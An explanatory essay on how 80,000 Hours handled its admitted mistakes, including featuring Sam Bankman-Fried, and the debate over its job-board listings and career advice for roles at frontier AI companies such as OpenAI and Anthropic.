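FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Investigators were soon looking into whether it had lent customers' money to Alameda, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud the following year. On 17 November 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote that it had held him up as a positive example and that "to say the least, we no longer endorse that". It said it felt shaken and would think about how it should have acted differently, but it did not yet call the endorsement a mistake.

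A few months later, 80,000 Hours wrote on its mistakes page that it should not have featured Sam Bankman-Fried prominently and that doing so was "a mistake we deeply regret and feel humbled by". It removed most references to him but kept the profile and the podcast page, with notes, for the public record. It also said it had updated its vetting procedures for such stories, but did not describe the new procedures.

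80,000 Hours plainly admits that featuring Bankman-Fried was a mistake, but it does not explain why. It could mean that the choice was reasonable but turned out terribly, or that it should have known better at the time. The change in vetting suggests the second, because better checks would be pointless if there had been nothing to find. But 80,000 Hours does not say what those checks would have found, or whether any of its staff had heard doubts about him before November 2022.

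Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* appeared within days of the bankruptcy, so the debate was already public when the staff wrote their entry. In March 2023, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reported that people had warned leaders of the movement from 2018 onwards that he was unethical, duplicitous and negligent as head of Alameda, and that the leaders had apparently dismissed the warnings.

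Some critics therefore thought that 80,000 Hours had admitted too little. They said that some of its staff had been among those who left Alameda early on, and that MacAskill had reportedly heard concerns too. One critic accepted that nobody should have been expected to foresee fraud on that scale, and that the organisation's decisions might have been right given what it knew. But this critic argued that if its leaders had heard the warnings, any account of the lessons learned should include them.

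The main defence is that doubts about a person's character are not evidence of a particular crime. *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, by someone who worked at Alameda for about three months in early 2018, pointed out that the people who left that year left before FTX existed. They could not have known first-hand about FTX's improper relationship with Alameda. Outsiders did not expect the collapse either. Todd has cited an early 2022 forecast in which about 40 users of the prediction site Metaculus put the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds that year at 1%.

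80,000 Hours was then part of Effective Ventures. According to the group's post *EV updates*, an outside investigation by the law firm Mintz found no evidence that the group's leaders had known about the fraud. The group also agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, as much as it had received from FTX in 2022.

This defence answers the accusation that 80,000 Hours should have predicted the fraud. It does much less to justify presenting Bankman-Fried as a role model, because a role model should meet a higher standard than showing no obvious signs of crime. If former colleagues considered him duplicitous, that was a good reason to leave him off the website even if FTX was 99% certain to stay solvent. So if anyone responsible for the profile knew of the accusations, featuring him was a mistake given what they knew at the time. If nobody did, the failure was that a small movement's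 main careers organisation had not heard what some people in the movement were saying about the movement's largest new donor.

Critics also said the podcast had given listeners false information. Wiblin had mentioned Bankman-Fried's reputation for frugality, including that he drove a Corolla and slept on a beanbag. Some people who knew Bankman-Fried thought this was misleading. Wiblin replied that he had believed the press reports, that Bankman-Fried had not contradicted them (although he had mentioned liking nice apartments), and that he was sorry if listeners had come away with a false impression. On its mistakes page, 80,000 Hours says only that it regrets some elements of how it handled the episode and links to a fuller discussion.

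Wiblin also regretted how he had discussed risk. The original notes for the episode compared a certain donation of $1 billion with a one-in-ten chance of donating $15 billion. The gamble has an expected value of $1.5 billion, so the notes recommended taking it. This assumes that the worst possible result is zero, which is plainly untrue of a gamble with other people's deposits. If each losing outcome did $1 billion worth of harm, the expected value would be 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 1, or $0.6 billion, and the certain donation would be better. Wiblin wrote that he should have asked about the possibility of harm, especially as 80,000 Hours had published an article in 2018 on how people trying to do good can make things worse.

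MacAskill said in November 2022 that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and that, if the accusations were true, Bankman-Fried had betrayed him. He discussed the subject at greater length in April 2024, in podcast interviews and in *Personal reflections on FTX*. The staff had stopped updating the mistakes page by then, so the entry still omits the 2018 warnings.

### The biology call

The last of the three admissions takes up only two sentences of 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022. 80,000 Hours disclosed that in a one-on-one call before 2019 it had given advice that was "too sanguine about the risks associated with some research in biology". The advisee then published some research to advance their career, but later regretted it because they thought it might contribute to "some of the groundwork for dangerous technologies" that people could develop in the future.

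80,000 Hours accepts that the advice itself was wrong, and does not blame the advisee for misunderstanding or say that the adviser had meant something more cautious. It is less definite about the consequences. It reports that the advisee thought the work might be dangerous, but doesn't say whether it agrees. It also doesn't say whether other people received similar advice, or what it has changed since.

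80,000 Hours may have good reasons for giving so little detail, since a fuller description could identify the advisee or draw attention to the research they wish they had not published. But it could have disclosed changes to its advising, such as a rule that advisers consult a biosecurity expert, without either risk. It described the new checks on its impact figures at length, but readers can't tell whether the same thing could happen again on an advising call.

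An organisation that counts successful career moves can also overlook this kind of error. Under the 2018 scoring system, a career change that built career capital could earn a point even when staff were unsure how it would work out. A young biologist who published a paper and moved up in the field might have looked like a modest success. 80,000 Hours had only just begun asking survey respondents directly whether it had made their careers worse.

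The biology case resembles the advice to take jobs at frontier AI companies to build career capital. In both, someone gains skills or a reputation now and may contribute to a dangerous technology later. The harm is hard to trace, since many people contribute to a field and no single paper or engineer is likely to be decisive. The replaceability argument can also be made in both cases, because another researcher might have published the same result and another engineer might have taken the job. In the biology entry, 80,000 Hours counted its advice as a mistake before anyone had shown that the research did harm, and did not use the replaceability argument as an excuse.

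The comparison works best for capabilities work. Someone who takes a safety job at an AI company may reduce the danger directly, whereas the only benefit that 80,000 Hours mentions in the biology case is to the advisee's career. A researcher can also leave a company on learning more about the risks, but cannot take back a published result. (The same is true of any advances an engineer makes before leaving.)

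The biology case was also much easier to admit. It concerned a single call with a person whom the organisation could identify and who had come to regret the result. No public article recommended the research, and 80,000 Hours had no continuing policy to defend. It gave its advice on AI jobs publicly to many people, some of whom are presumably still glad they followed it, so one former employee's regret would not settle whether the advice was bad.

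### What prompted the admissions

The evidence behind each admission came mainly from outside 80,000 Hours. Cotra worked for the organisation's largest funder, which had a strong interest in knowing whether the figures were right, and she could go directly to the people concerned. After FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours could not keep praising Bankman-Fried. In the biology case, it wrote only that it had "become aware" of the problem, but the advisee probably told them, since the regret was the advisee's.

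The funder's check was the only one of the three that someone could deliberately repeat. It caught an error that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years, since people whose careers have gone well have little reason to complain that 80,000 Hours took too much credit. Scandals and regrets expose mistakes only after the advice has gone wrong for somebody.

None of the admissions required 80,000 Hours to give up anything it still wanted to do. It could replace the scoring system, which many donors had not found useful. It removed its links to the FTX Future Fund on 30 November 2022, after the fund's entire staff had resigned, so readers lost no chance of a job there. The biology call had taken place years earlier. Admitting a mistake about frontier AI companies would have meant giving up more, because those companies were still hiring and 80,000 Hours still wanted some of its readers to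 work there.

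## The advice to work at leading AI labs and the first complaints, 2022 to early 2024

By spring 2022, 80,000 Hours was advertising capabilities jobs at frontier AI companies. It later set out the arguments in detail in an October 2022 survey of expert opinion and a June 2023 career review.

### The anonymous survey

For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance AI capabilities. It picked people it thought knew most about the question and who it knew held a range of views. Eleven replied, and it published their replies in full, without names.

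The first version had only ten replies. A weekly summary of EA Forum posts, supported by the research group Rethink Priorities, counted two that mostly favoured such roles, four that said it depended, three that were mostly against and one that was strongly against. These counts reflect one reader's judgement, and half of the people asked never replied, so they can't establish what most experts thought. But the mix of replies does show that 80,000 Hours had not simply collected support for its job listings.

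People who favoured these roles mostly thought that one employee would do little to speed up AI and could do more good in other ways. One respondent wished the companies would slow down, but still told people early in their careers that they should probably take a technical job at one if it suited them better than their other options. This respondent thought the skills they gained in a junior role would probably do more good than their work did harm. Several respondents added that safety and capabilities work overlap. For instance, research that helps a model handle unfamiliar situations can make it both safer and more useful.

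One respondent thought the danger depended mainly on whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI could deal with each other and the public in good faith. In their view, a capabilities job at a large company would be worth taking if the employee could, without deception, lower by 1% that company's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it. Lowering it by 0.1% might not be enough, and anyone unable to judge whether they were having such an effect should probably not do capabilities research anywhere. Very few junior engineers could meet this condition, so the answer gives little support to ordinary capabilities jobs.

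Opponents worried most about time. One of them imagined a problem in alignment (the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend) that would take 20 years to solve without artificial general intelligence (AGI) to study, and 10 years with it. In this scenario, humanity might have only five years after inventing AGI before somebody used it disastrously. Researchers could do half the work in those five years, but the other half would need ten years of work before AGI arrived. They would fail if AGI came sooner, so anyone who sped up its arrival would be taking away time they needed. This respondent advised against advancing capabilities at all or, if that was unavoidable, advised doing it in private.

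Another opponent objected most to employees publishing advances, releasing models openly and drawing more people into the field, and told readers who wanted a job in AI to find a company that did none of these things. A third called it "extremely irresponsible" to speed up progress in the belief that better models would make safety research easier, or that the more careful companies should build them first.

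Some of the most useful answers did not take a side on capabilities jobs in general. One respondent warned that a person might join OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, make friends among AI researchers and end up believing the risk was overblown, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. This respondent favoured taking a capabilities job for the skills, but only for people who kept reading about AI risk and stayed friends with others who worried about it. Another respondent thought the label "capabilities" was a poor guide to whether a project was good or bad. They were most concerned about work that removes bottlenecks on the way to AGI, such as making large models cheaper to train. They advised people to avoid such work, even if they would learn a lot, unless it had a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards. They thought students should not worry, since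 most student projects end up mattering very little.

### One more researcher among 6,000

One respondent tried to estimate how much a single person adds. About 6,000 authors attended the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so one more researcher would increase the total by 1/6,000. The respondent thought the benefits of another safety-minded person in the field were likely to be much larger, because that person might learn something that later proved important for safety, become a leader in a new area, or influence norms inside an AI company.

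If all authors contributed equally and progress rose in proportion to their number, a year of one person's work would bring AI forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about an hour and a half. Unlike the replaceability argument, this estimate does not depend on the assumption that someone else would have taken the job, which would make the effect even smaller.

But researchers do not contribute equally. The respondent who called acceleration irresponsible also wrote that AI talent is extremely concentrated, and that top researchers and engineers single-handedly account for large amounts of progress. If the best 100 of the 6,000 produced half of all progress, each would bring AI forward by nearly two days a year, 30 times the average, while each of the others would bring it forward by about 45 minutes. 80,000 Hours aims its advice at unusually able people, and frontier AI companies can choose among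 many applicants. A reader who gets an offer may therefore well be above average, though a new graduate is still unlikely to be among the top 100.

The number of NeurIPS authors is also a poor measure of how many people advance the most capable models. Many authors work on problems with little connection to those models, so the number overstates the size of the group and understates each member's share. It also leaves out engineers who build the models without publishing, which has the opposite effect.

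The respondent said that the argument did not apply to big actors such as major companies or funders. 80,000 Hours is neither, but its advice reaches many people. If it persuaded 100 average researchers to take capabilities jobs they would not otherwise have taken, the effect would grow from an hour and a half to about six days for each year they worked. The benefits would grow too, so this doesn't show that the advice was bad, but 80,000 Hours could not treat the harm as negligible merely because each reader's share was.

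Reaching advanced AI even a few days sooner matters only if it does harm. The respondent did not think it reduced safety much at that point, compared with the benefit of being better prepared closer to the critical period. The opponent with the 20-year problem thought that time was the scarcest resource, and dividing by 6,000 can't settle that disagreement.

### What the June 2023 review recommended

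80,000 Hours drew on the survey, a second follow-up survey and other research for its career review of work at leading AI labs. In the title of the EA Forum version, it asked whether readers should work at one, including in non-safety roles, and it answered "it's complicated". It thought such a job was the best option for some readers, but that some roles might be very harmful.

80,000 Hours was most confident in its argument that jobs at frontier AI companies built career capital. It said the companies were successful and growing fast, so employees would learn how to get things done, meet impressive people and gain a respected name for their CV. They would also learn about AI, including technical skills that were hard to get elsewhere. This argument fitted 80,000 Hours' 2017 change of mind about career capital, because experience in AI is much more relevant to AI risk than experience in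 consulting. It still advised readers to compare these jobs with alternatives such as a doctorate.

80,000 Hours thought that career capital was probably the biggest effect of such a job for people early in their careers, and that a beginner would probably not have much impact "whether for good or for bad". If so, the value of a junior capabilities job depends almost entirely on what the person does afterwards. Someone who moves to safety work after three years may do a lot of good, but if they stay and are promoted, their effect on capabilities grows and the original reason for taking the job no longer applies. 80,000 Hours gave no figures on how many people moved to safety work.

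It did advise readers to keep that option open by continuing to spend time with people concerned about safety, constantly asking themselves whether they could leave, and ideally having enough savings to cover six to twelve months. It advised people who were unusually sensitive to social pressure not to take these jobs. It also repeated the survey's warning that employees can change their minds without hearing a good argument. It thought this mattered less than before, because it had the impression that the companies were becoming more concerned about the risks. That impression is weak support for this view, since a company can express concern about risk and still reward its staff for speed.

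80,000 Hours also said readers could do good while in the job, through safety research, policy work and information security, where staff could help prevent the theft of dangerous models. It suggested that employees in any role could become part of a company's "conscience" by speaking up, or in serious cases by resigning or blowing the whistle. It took this idea from a survey respondent, who had recommended spending at least 95% of working time doing the job well, because managers listen more to criticism from high performers. For someone in a capabilities role, doing the job well means advancing capabilities, so following this advice increases both their influence and the harm they might do.

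80,000 Hours guessed that slower progress in AI capabilities would be better, other things being equal, because society would have more time to reduce the risks. It then gave four reasons why faster progress might sometimes help:

- The line between safety and capabilities research is blurred, and people have a poor record of predicting which research will turn out to help safety.
- If today's more careful companies move quickly, less careful ones may find it harder to enter the field.
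- Some work makes existing models more useful without making them more dangerous, and people could use those models to reduce risk.
- Computing power may keep growing even if research slows down. When research resumed, developers could use all the accumulated hardware at once, and AI might improve too suddenly for safety researchers to keep up.

After weighing these, it concluded that broadly advancing capabilities was "probably harmful", but thought that many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, would not be harmful and could be beneficial. The two claims are compatible if junior staff contribute very little, or if they mostly do the less dangerous kinds of work. Readers had to decide whether either condition was true of a particular vacancy.

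80,000 Hours named kinds of work to avoid, including making the training of very large models more efficient through better designs, training methods or hardware. It also guessed that marketing, commercialisation and fundraising roles were somewhat likely to be harmful because they add to hype and speed up development. Both warnings closely follow answers in the survey, but the exception differs. The survey respondent had excused work on bottlenecks only if it had a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards, whereas 80,000 Hours told readers not to take such jobs "unless you feel awesome about the lab being a force for good".

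The exception therefore depended on a judgment that 80,000 Hours had declined to make. It wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "seem reasonably inclined towards safety" and that any or all of them might be balancing success and caution well, but that it wasn't really sure. It did not feel confident enough to say which of them people should work for or avoid, and told readers to form their own views. On the EA Forum, a commenter asked for more help in choosing and suggested that 80,000 Hours was well placed to take a stronger position. The reply was that 80,000 Hours had no confident view beyond the sentence already in the review, though reaching one would be useful. An applicant was unlikely to be able to tell which companies were a force for good if an organisation with advisers, surveys and contacts in the field could not.

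The version on 80,000 Hours' own website, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, had much the same text in May 2024, with "company" in place of "lab" in most sentences. It referred readers to an article by Holden Karnofsky for more on how a careful company could reduce risk. In a footnote, it disclosed that Karnofsky had co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, but did not mention his marriage to a co-founder of Anthropic.

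### Knowledge and guesses

80,000 Hours was open about its uncertainty. It described the review as based on a "medium-depth investigation", with gaps likely to remain, and it worded some claims much more cautiously than others:

| Claim in the review | How 80,000 Hours presented it |
|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies are among the best places to gain career capital in AI | As a fact |
| A careful leading company could be a huge force for good, and a careless one a huge danger | As possibilities, with examples of each |
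| Many capabilities roles, especially junior ones, will not be harmful | As its considered view |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are reasonably inclined towards safety | As an impression it was "not really sure" about |
| Broadly advancing capabilities is probably harmful | As its "best guess" |
| It is good to recommend some roles that could harmfully advance capabilities | As a guess it "could easily change" |

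80,000 Hours made its firmest claim about the benefit to the employee. Its views on whether the work would help or harm everyone else were mostly opinion or guesswork. This may have reflected the evidence accurately, because it is much easier to see that engineers learn a lot at OpenAI than to work out their effect on the risk of catastrophe. But it meant that the case for non-safety jobs rested on a fairly certain benefit to the employee and a very uncertain effect on the world.

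The last guess was also ethical. 80,000 Hours referred readers to MacAskill's 2017 article on harmful jobs, but found it "really unclear" how jobs that advance AI capabilities fitted that article's framework. One difficulty was that a leading company might be crucial to preventing a catastrophe, and many value systems treat failing to prevent a catastrophe as about as bad as causing one. But a company's importance does not make every job there necessary, so an engineer who makes training cheaper can't justify the work merely by pointing to the company's safety team.

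### Career capital roles on the job board

80,000 Hours had defended listing capabilities jobs more than a year before it published the review. In *There are currently more than 100 open EA-aligned tech jobs*, Becker (2022) counted 115 openings in late April 2022 for people such as software engineers and product managers. A job qualified if it was on the 80,000 Hours job board or at an organisation on a list of groups aligned with effective altruism.

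Niel Bowerman, who led the job board, commented that he did not think every role on it had a direct impact. Staff had listed several technical roles, including some in AI capabilities, mainly for career capital. He wanted people to take these roles so they could later contribute more directly to making the development of powerful AI go well.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, asked readers of the same post not to work in capabilities research at all, especially at companies trying to build AGI. He thought few jobs caused as much harm. He had heard only bad reports of people in non-safety jobs who tried to make these companies safer from within, and he doubted that a junior engineer could change them. He did not object to DeepMind's safety teams. His evidence was second-hand, but it is relevant to the idea of becoming a company's conscience, which 80,000 Hours recommended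 in 2023.

The staff were selective about which jobs they listed. Of the 11 openings Becker found at OpenAI, only two were on the job board, both for engineers working on research. The nine left off included a product manager and an engineer for a "monetization platform". But another commenter, Michael Chen, pointed out that people would assume any listed job was a great way to have an impact. He proposed a standard note on such vacancies, saying that the role could build career capital but that other jobs would be better for making a direct difference. By May 2023 the board had a filter that excluded "career development" roles, according to a later comment under Becker's post. The filter helped users who knew about the distinction, but a warning on the vacancy itself would also have reached those who didn't.

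### Remmelt Ellen's complaint

In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, who posts under his first name, wrote privately to 80,000 Hours staff about the jobs they listed at OpenAI and Anthropic. He asked for a response within two weeks and said he would otherwise raise the matter publicly. He did so on 7 February 2024, in a comment on his own EA Forum post. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt, 2024), the post itself, argues more broadly that even safety researchers do harm by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

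His complaint about the job board did not depend on that argument. He had found these vacancies in the AI safety category, under a heading that described the jobs as "handpicked" to help users tackle the world's most pressing problems. Several had no obvious connection with safety:

| Company | Role | Work described in the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | IT engineer, support | Looking after office computers, the local network and audiovisual equipment |
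| OpenAI | Full-stack software engineer | Building and deploying powerful AI systems and products |
| Anthropic | Technical product manager | Quickly making prototypes of products and services for users |
| Anthropic | Prompt engineer and librarian | Finding and recording the best ways to use models for customers' tasks |

Remmelt also objected that applicants got no warning about what he saw as the companies' risky behaviour. He argued that OpenAI's push to build larger models had led Google and others to copy it, and that Anthropic seemed to be going the same way. In another email, on 16 May 2023, he suggested adding a cautionary line to the job descriptions, because people would look at vacancies without reading the rest of the website. He had also read the anonymous survey and questioned whether 80,000 Hours should trust advice from researchers whom technology companies paid or funded.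 Because the respondents were anonymous, readers could not check how many of them received such money.

According to Remmelt, the staff removed one of the jobs he had flagged, a full-stack software engineering role on OpenAI's human data team. They told him that it looked potentially more focused on capabilities than the posting they had originally received. Otherwise he thought little had changed by February 2024. The board still listed jobs such as research engineer for product, prompt engineer, IT support and senior software engineer.

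Some of his own claims were guesses. In 2023 he wrote that he would not be surprised if at least half of the board's users knew little about the companies' history. By 2024 he was treating this majority as established and criticising the staff for failing to account for it.

Benjamin Hilton, who had written the career review, replied the same day that 80,000 Hours disagreed with Remmelt about safety research. He said the core reason for listing jobs at these companies was that working there could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". He added that the organisation listed only roles consistent with the considerations in his review.

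That last claim is hard to test, because hardly any vacancy would be clearly inconsistent with the review. A job developing products looks like commercialisation, which 80,000 Hours had called somewhat likely to be harmful, but readers could take even those jobs if they felt very good about the company. Hilton was also more definite in his reply than in the review, where he had presented the policy of recommending possibly harmful roles as a guess.

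Remmelt answered with a long criticism of the review. He asked why 80,000 Hours had presented its preference for slower progress as a guess, but wrote that it "thought" a careful company could be a huge force for good. He was right that wording affects how readers weigh each side, but he overlooked the review's equally direct statement that a careless or unlucky company could be a huge danger to the world. He found the advice on reducing the downsides of these jobs thoughtful, and proposed linking to it just above the button that took users to each vacancy.

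On 12 February Hilton's colleague Conor Barnes explained that the company descriptions on the job board had linked to the review from June 2023 until a few weeks before the complaint, when staff accidentally deleted the links while making other changes. They had not noticed the deletion at the time, and had now put the links back. Remmelt's description of the board was therefore accurate when he posted it.

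Barnes also said that staff had removed the listing for a prompt engineer and librarian at Anthropic because it was "not above the current bar for inclusion". Remmelt had named that role in his first email, nine months earlier. Barnes did not say whether the bar had risen since then or the listing had always fallen below it, and so did not admit that including it had been a mistake.

Remmelt had also asked whether 80,000 Hours knew how many people read the review before clicking on a vacancy. Neither Hilton nor Barnes answered this question in the thread. The review contained nearly all of the organisation's doubts about these jobs, so anyone who skipped it saw a handpicked vacancy at an AI company without seeing that the recommendation involved guesswork.

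## The July 2024 dispute over listing OpenAI jobs

In February 2024, 80,000 Hours was still defending its listings of non-safety jobs at frontier AI companies. By early July, it listed only security and safety jobs at OpenAI. That spring, safety staff had left OpenAI, accused its leaders of neglecting safety work, and revealed that the company had threatened to take back shares they had already earned. Critics wanted the remaining OpenAI listings removed too. During the dispute, Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, explained how he decided what to list.

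### What happened at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on "superalignment", which means getting AI systems that are much smarter than humans to do what humans intend. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models.

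In the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never got close to that amount. They said OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. One said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after it started. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

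Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back after a staff revolt. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

OpenAI moved the team's remaining members to other parts of the company. Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety staff, and Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that the companies thought safety work should happen throughout the business. Critics answered that a dedicated team was the best way to secure resources. At OpenAI, even a dedicated team had not been enough to secure them, and Kahn's sources said Sutskever had been its only member with the influence to win arguments over compute.

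Sutskever and Leike, the team's two leaders, both left in mid-May. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Kahn counted at least six safety researchers, including Kokotajlo, who had left in recent months. In early June a group of whistleblowers accused OpenAI of putting profits and growth first, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

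Not everyone who left OpenAI concluded that others should stay away. Goldman (2024) reported that Leike ended his criticism by telling employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

On 17 May Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it, could lose all the shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes a blog, quoted her account that day.

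Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. He wrote that the clause should never have been in its documents and that he had not known about it (his reply appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Vox then published leaked papers that cast doubt on his claim that he had not known. According to Business Insider, one was an April 2023 document, signed by Altman, that set up the company handling OpenAI's shares. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* interpreted the papers as suggesting that Altman did know. A signature on incorporation papers does not prove that he had read every clause. But his apology had already confirmed that the threat had been in the documents, and this was what mattered most to a job seeker.

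The accusations about Altman's dealings with the board are harder to assess. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) quotes Helen Toner, a former board member, as saying that the board learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. She also said that Altman hid his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, several times gave the board false information about safety processes, and lied to other members to try to push her out. Toner had been in a bitter dispute with Altman, so her account is weaker evidence than the exit documents, whose main threat he acknowledged.

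### Raemon's case for removing the listings

On 3 July, the user Raemon argued on the EA Forum and LessWrong that effective altruist organisations should stop giving OpenAI free help with recruitment. He thought OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless, and had done too little serious work on preventing catastrophe, to justify that help. He named 80,000 Hours because its job board seemed to be the largest source of such recruits. He did not consult the organisation first, because he had found that private discussions of such matters tended to paralyse people. He also opposed listing Anthropic jobs, but found that case less clear.

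He accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI, but said they would need an explicit plan for dealing with its culture, the strength to keep their own judgment under pressure, and the ability to tell research that reduces catastrophic risk from research that mostly improves the next product. He thought few people had all of these and that a job board was a poor way to find them. He was content for 80,000 Hours to keep its long career review of work at AI companies, because it at least helped readers think the decision through. But he disagreed with the review and wanted staff to revise it, because the claim that OpenAI seemed inclined towards safety now looked false to him, or at least much less true.

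Much of Raemon's case rested on the departures of safety researchers, who had left OpenAI in two waves. Several people in the second wave had said publicly that they no longer trusted the company. The first group had said little, but Raemon guessed that most of them had signed non-disparagement agreements, in which case outsiders could infer almost nothing from their silence. The day after his post, he added that he would not bet that Leike and Kokotajlo wanted everyone else to leave, and that he knew people he respected who still worked there.

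Security jobs were the hardest case for Raemon. He called it somewhat plausible that a security engineer who stops thieves from stealing a dangerous model does useful work even if the company's safety culture is bad. He still wanted the listings removed, because he thought OpenAI had exploited the movement and that the movement should respond with pressure. He admitted that he had no decisive argument for this.

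Pressure works only if the other side cares. Ben Millwood, who mostly supported 80,000 Hours' policy, doubted that anyone at OpenAI would lose sleep over a missing advertisement. Raemon agreed that the movement had no bargaining power and said he was more concerned about how the listings affected its own thinking. That left little reason to remove security jobs in particular, and he stopped arguing for it in his first reply to Barnes. (Raemon's appeal also covered other job services. In 2026 the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* was advertising a data centre security job at OpenAI.)

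Raemon also suggested how OpenAI could regain its good standing. He wanted actions that a company would be very unlikely to take if it merely wanted to look responsible. A new safety team or a promise to take part in official testing would not count, because OpenAI could do the minimum, and an apology from Altman would count for little. Raemon would reconsider his view of the company if Altman really left. He would also pay attention if other senior leaders or new board members admitted what had gone wrong, held Altman accountable, and could name technical findings that would change their plans to build ever larger models. Even these changes would only lead him to look at the evidence again. He thought most of them were unlikely, so in practice he was proposing to remove the jobs indefinitely.

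### What Barnes conceded and defended

Barnes replied on the EA Forum less than two hours later. He agreed that OpenAI had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness" and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise work on existential safety (preventing human extinction and comparable disasters). He disagreed with Raemon mainly about what this meant for the job board.

He wrote that staff had cut the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work since the news stories of about a month earlier, leaving a small percentage of the jobs that the company advertised. He argued that people in security would probably be doing good work, because even a reckless company would not want competitors to get its models, and the world was safer if the models did not leak. He also thought it good for talented people to take safety jobs, even if they lacked political power and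 the company treated their work as secondary to capabilities.

His defence of security jobs is stronger, because OpenAI's interests in security largely match the public's. A safety researcher depends more on the leadership's goodwill. If managers withhold chips or ignore the findings, the researcher may still publish something useful to other companies, but will do little to make OpenAI safer.

Barnes described the jobs he had dropped as "more tangentially safety-related". Remmelt Ellen, whose earlier complaints had led staff to remove two listings, objected on 19 July that this left out part of the old policy. He quoted Benjamin Hilton, who had defended non-safety roles five months earlier. Ellen was right, because the job board had advertised IT support and ordinary software engineering at OpenAI, and IT support can't sensibly be called tangential safety work.

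The cut was therefore larger than Barnes's phrase implied. Barnes attributed it to his reduced confidence in OpenAI and did not say that the earlier listings had been wrong. His explanation is partly reasonable, since the exit agreements became public only in May. But Remmelt had objected to the non-safety jobs a year earlier, for reasons that did not depend on the new evidence. He also pointed out that the board still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic.

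### Whether a listing endorses the company

Barnes's general defence was that "we don't conceptualize the board as endorsing organisations". He wrote that staff chose jobs for their impact or career capital, and that some good jobs were at organisations whose mission he disagreed with.

Several commenters thought that readers would take a listing as an endorsement whatever the staff intended. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote that 80,000 Hours was known for helping people do good with their careers, and that it did in effect endorse many of the organisations on its board. He added that a casual visitor could hardly guess which ones it did not endorse. Yonatan Cale said that he had regularly used the board as a path to impact despite the disclaimers, and that many others had too. Another commenter, calebp, supported Barnes's policy but worried that people who saw one recommended job at OpenAI would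 assume the others were good too. He thought that assumption would be reasonable for most companies on the board.

Remmelt again cited the word "handpicked" in the slogan at the top of the board, which he said was still there in late July. The word implies that somebody has judged each vacancy worth taking, but it describes the jobs, not the employers, so it does not contradict Barnes. Jeff Kaufman defended this distinction, writing that the board endorsed roles and that the right person in the right role could do a great deal of good at a very harmful organisation.

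This is consistent, but the employer still matters. A commenter called Rebecca argued that recommending a role requires judging the company, because 80,000 Hours must believe that a newcomer who knows nothing of the company's internal politics can do the job well. She pointed to the compute that OpenAI had promised and withheld. Technical researchers without enough compute can't do their work properly, and they may not build much career capital either, because they spend their time learning to form alliances inside the company.

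A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* asked whether the board should also advertise a job as an environmental manager at British Petroleum. Such a manager might clean up spills and protect local people from toxic chemicals, but the same work could improve the company's reputation and help it avoid regulation while its main business went on damaging the climate. Safety work could likewise make AI products easier to sell and laws against them harder to pass. Another commenter agreed with all of this but saw real considerations on both sides, and so did not find the oil job obviously unacceptable. The comparison shows how a good role can support a harmful business, but not which effect is larger.

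Barnes has also acted on a judgment about a whole organisation. In an undated EA Forum comment, he wrote that he had taken down the opportunities at Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, after reading news about it, and had not announced this. He counted the job board among organisations that opposed working with Manifund in future. Since the board has judged an employer as a whole, and not only individual roles, users have some reason to read meaning into which employers remain.

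Oliver Habryka of LessWrong compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency, which must be willing to give bad ratings for its good ones to mean anything. He recalled that many people had trusted what the movement said about Sam Bankman-Fried, with terrible results. The comparison is fair, but a rating agency publishes its low ratings. Barnes rejected some OpenAI jobs that looked related to safety, and the board's users could not see which ones or why.

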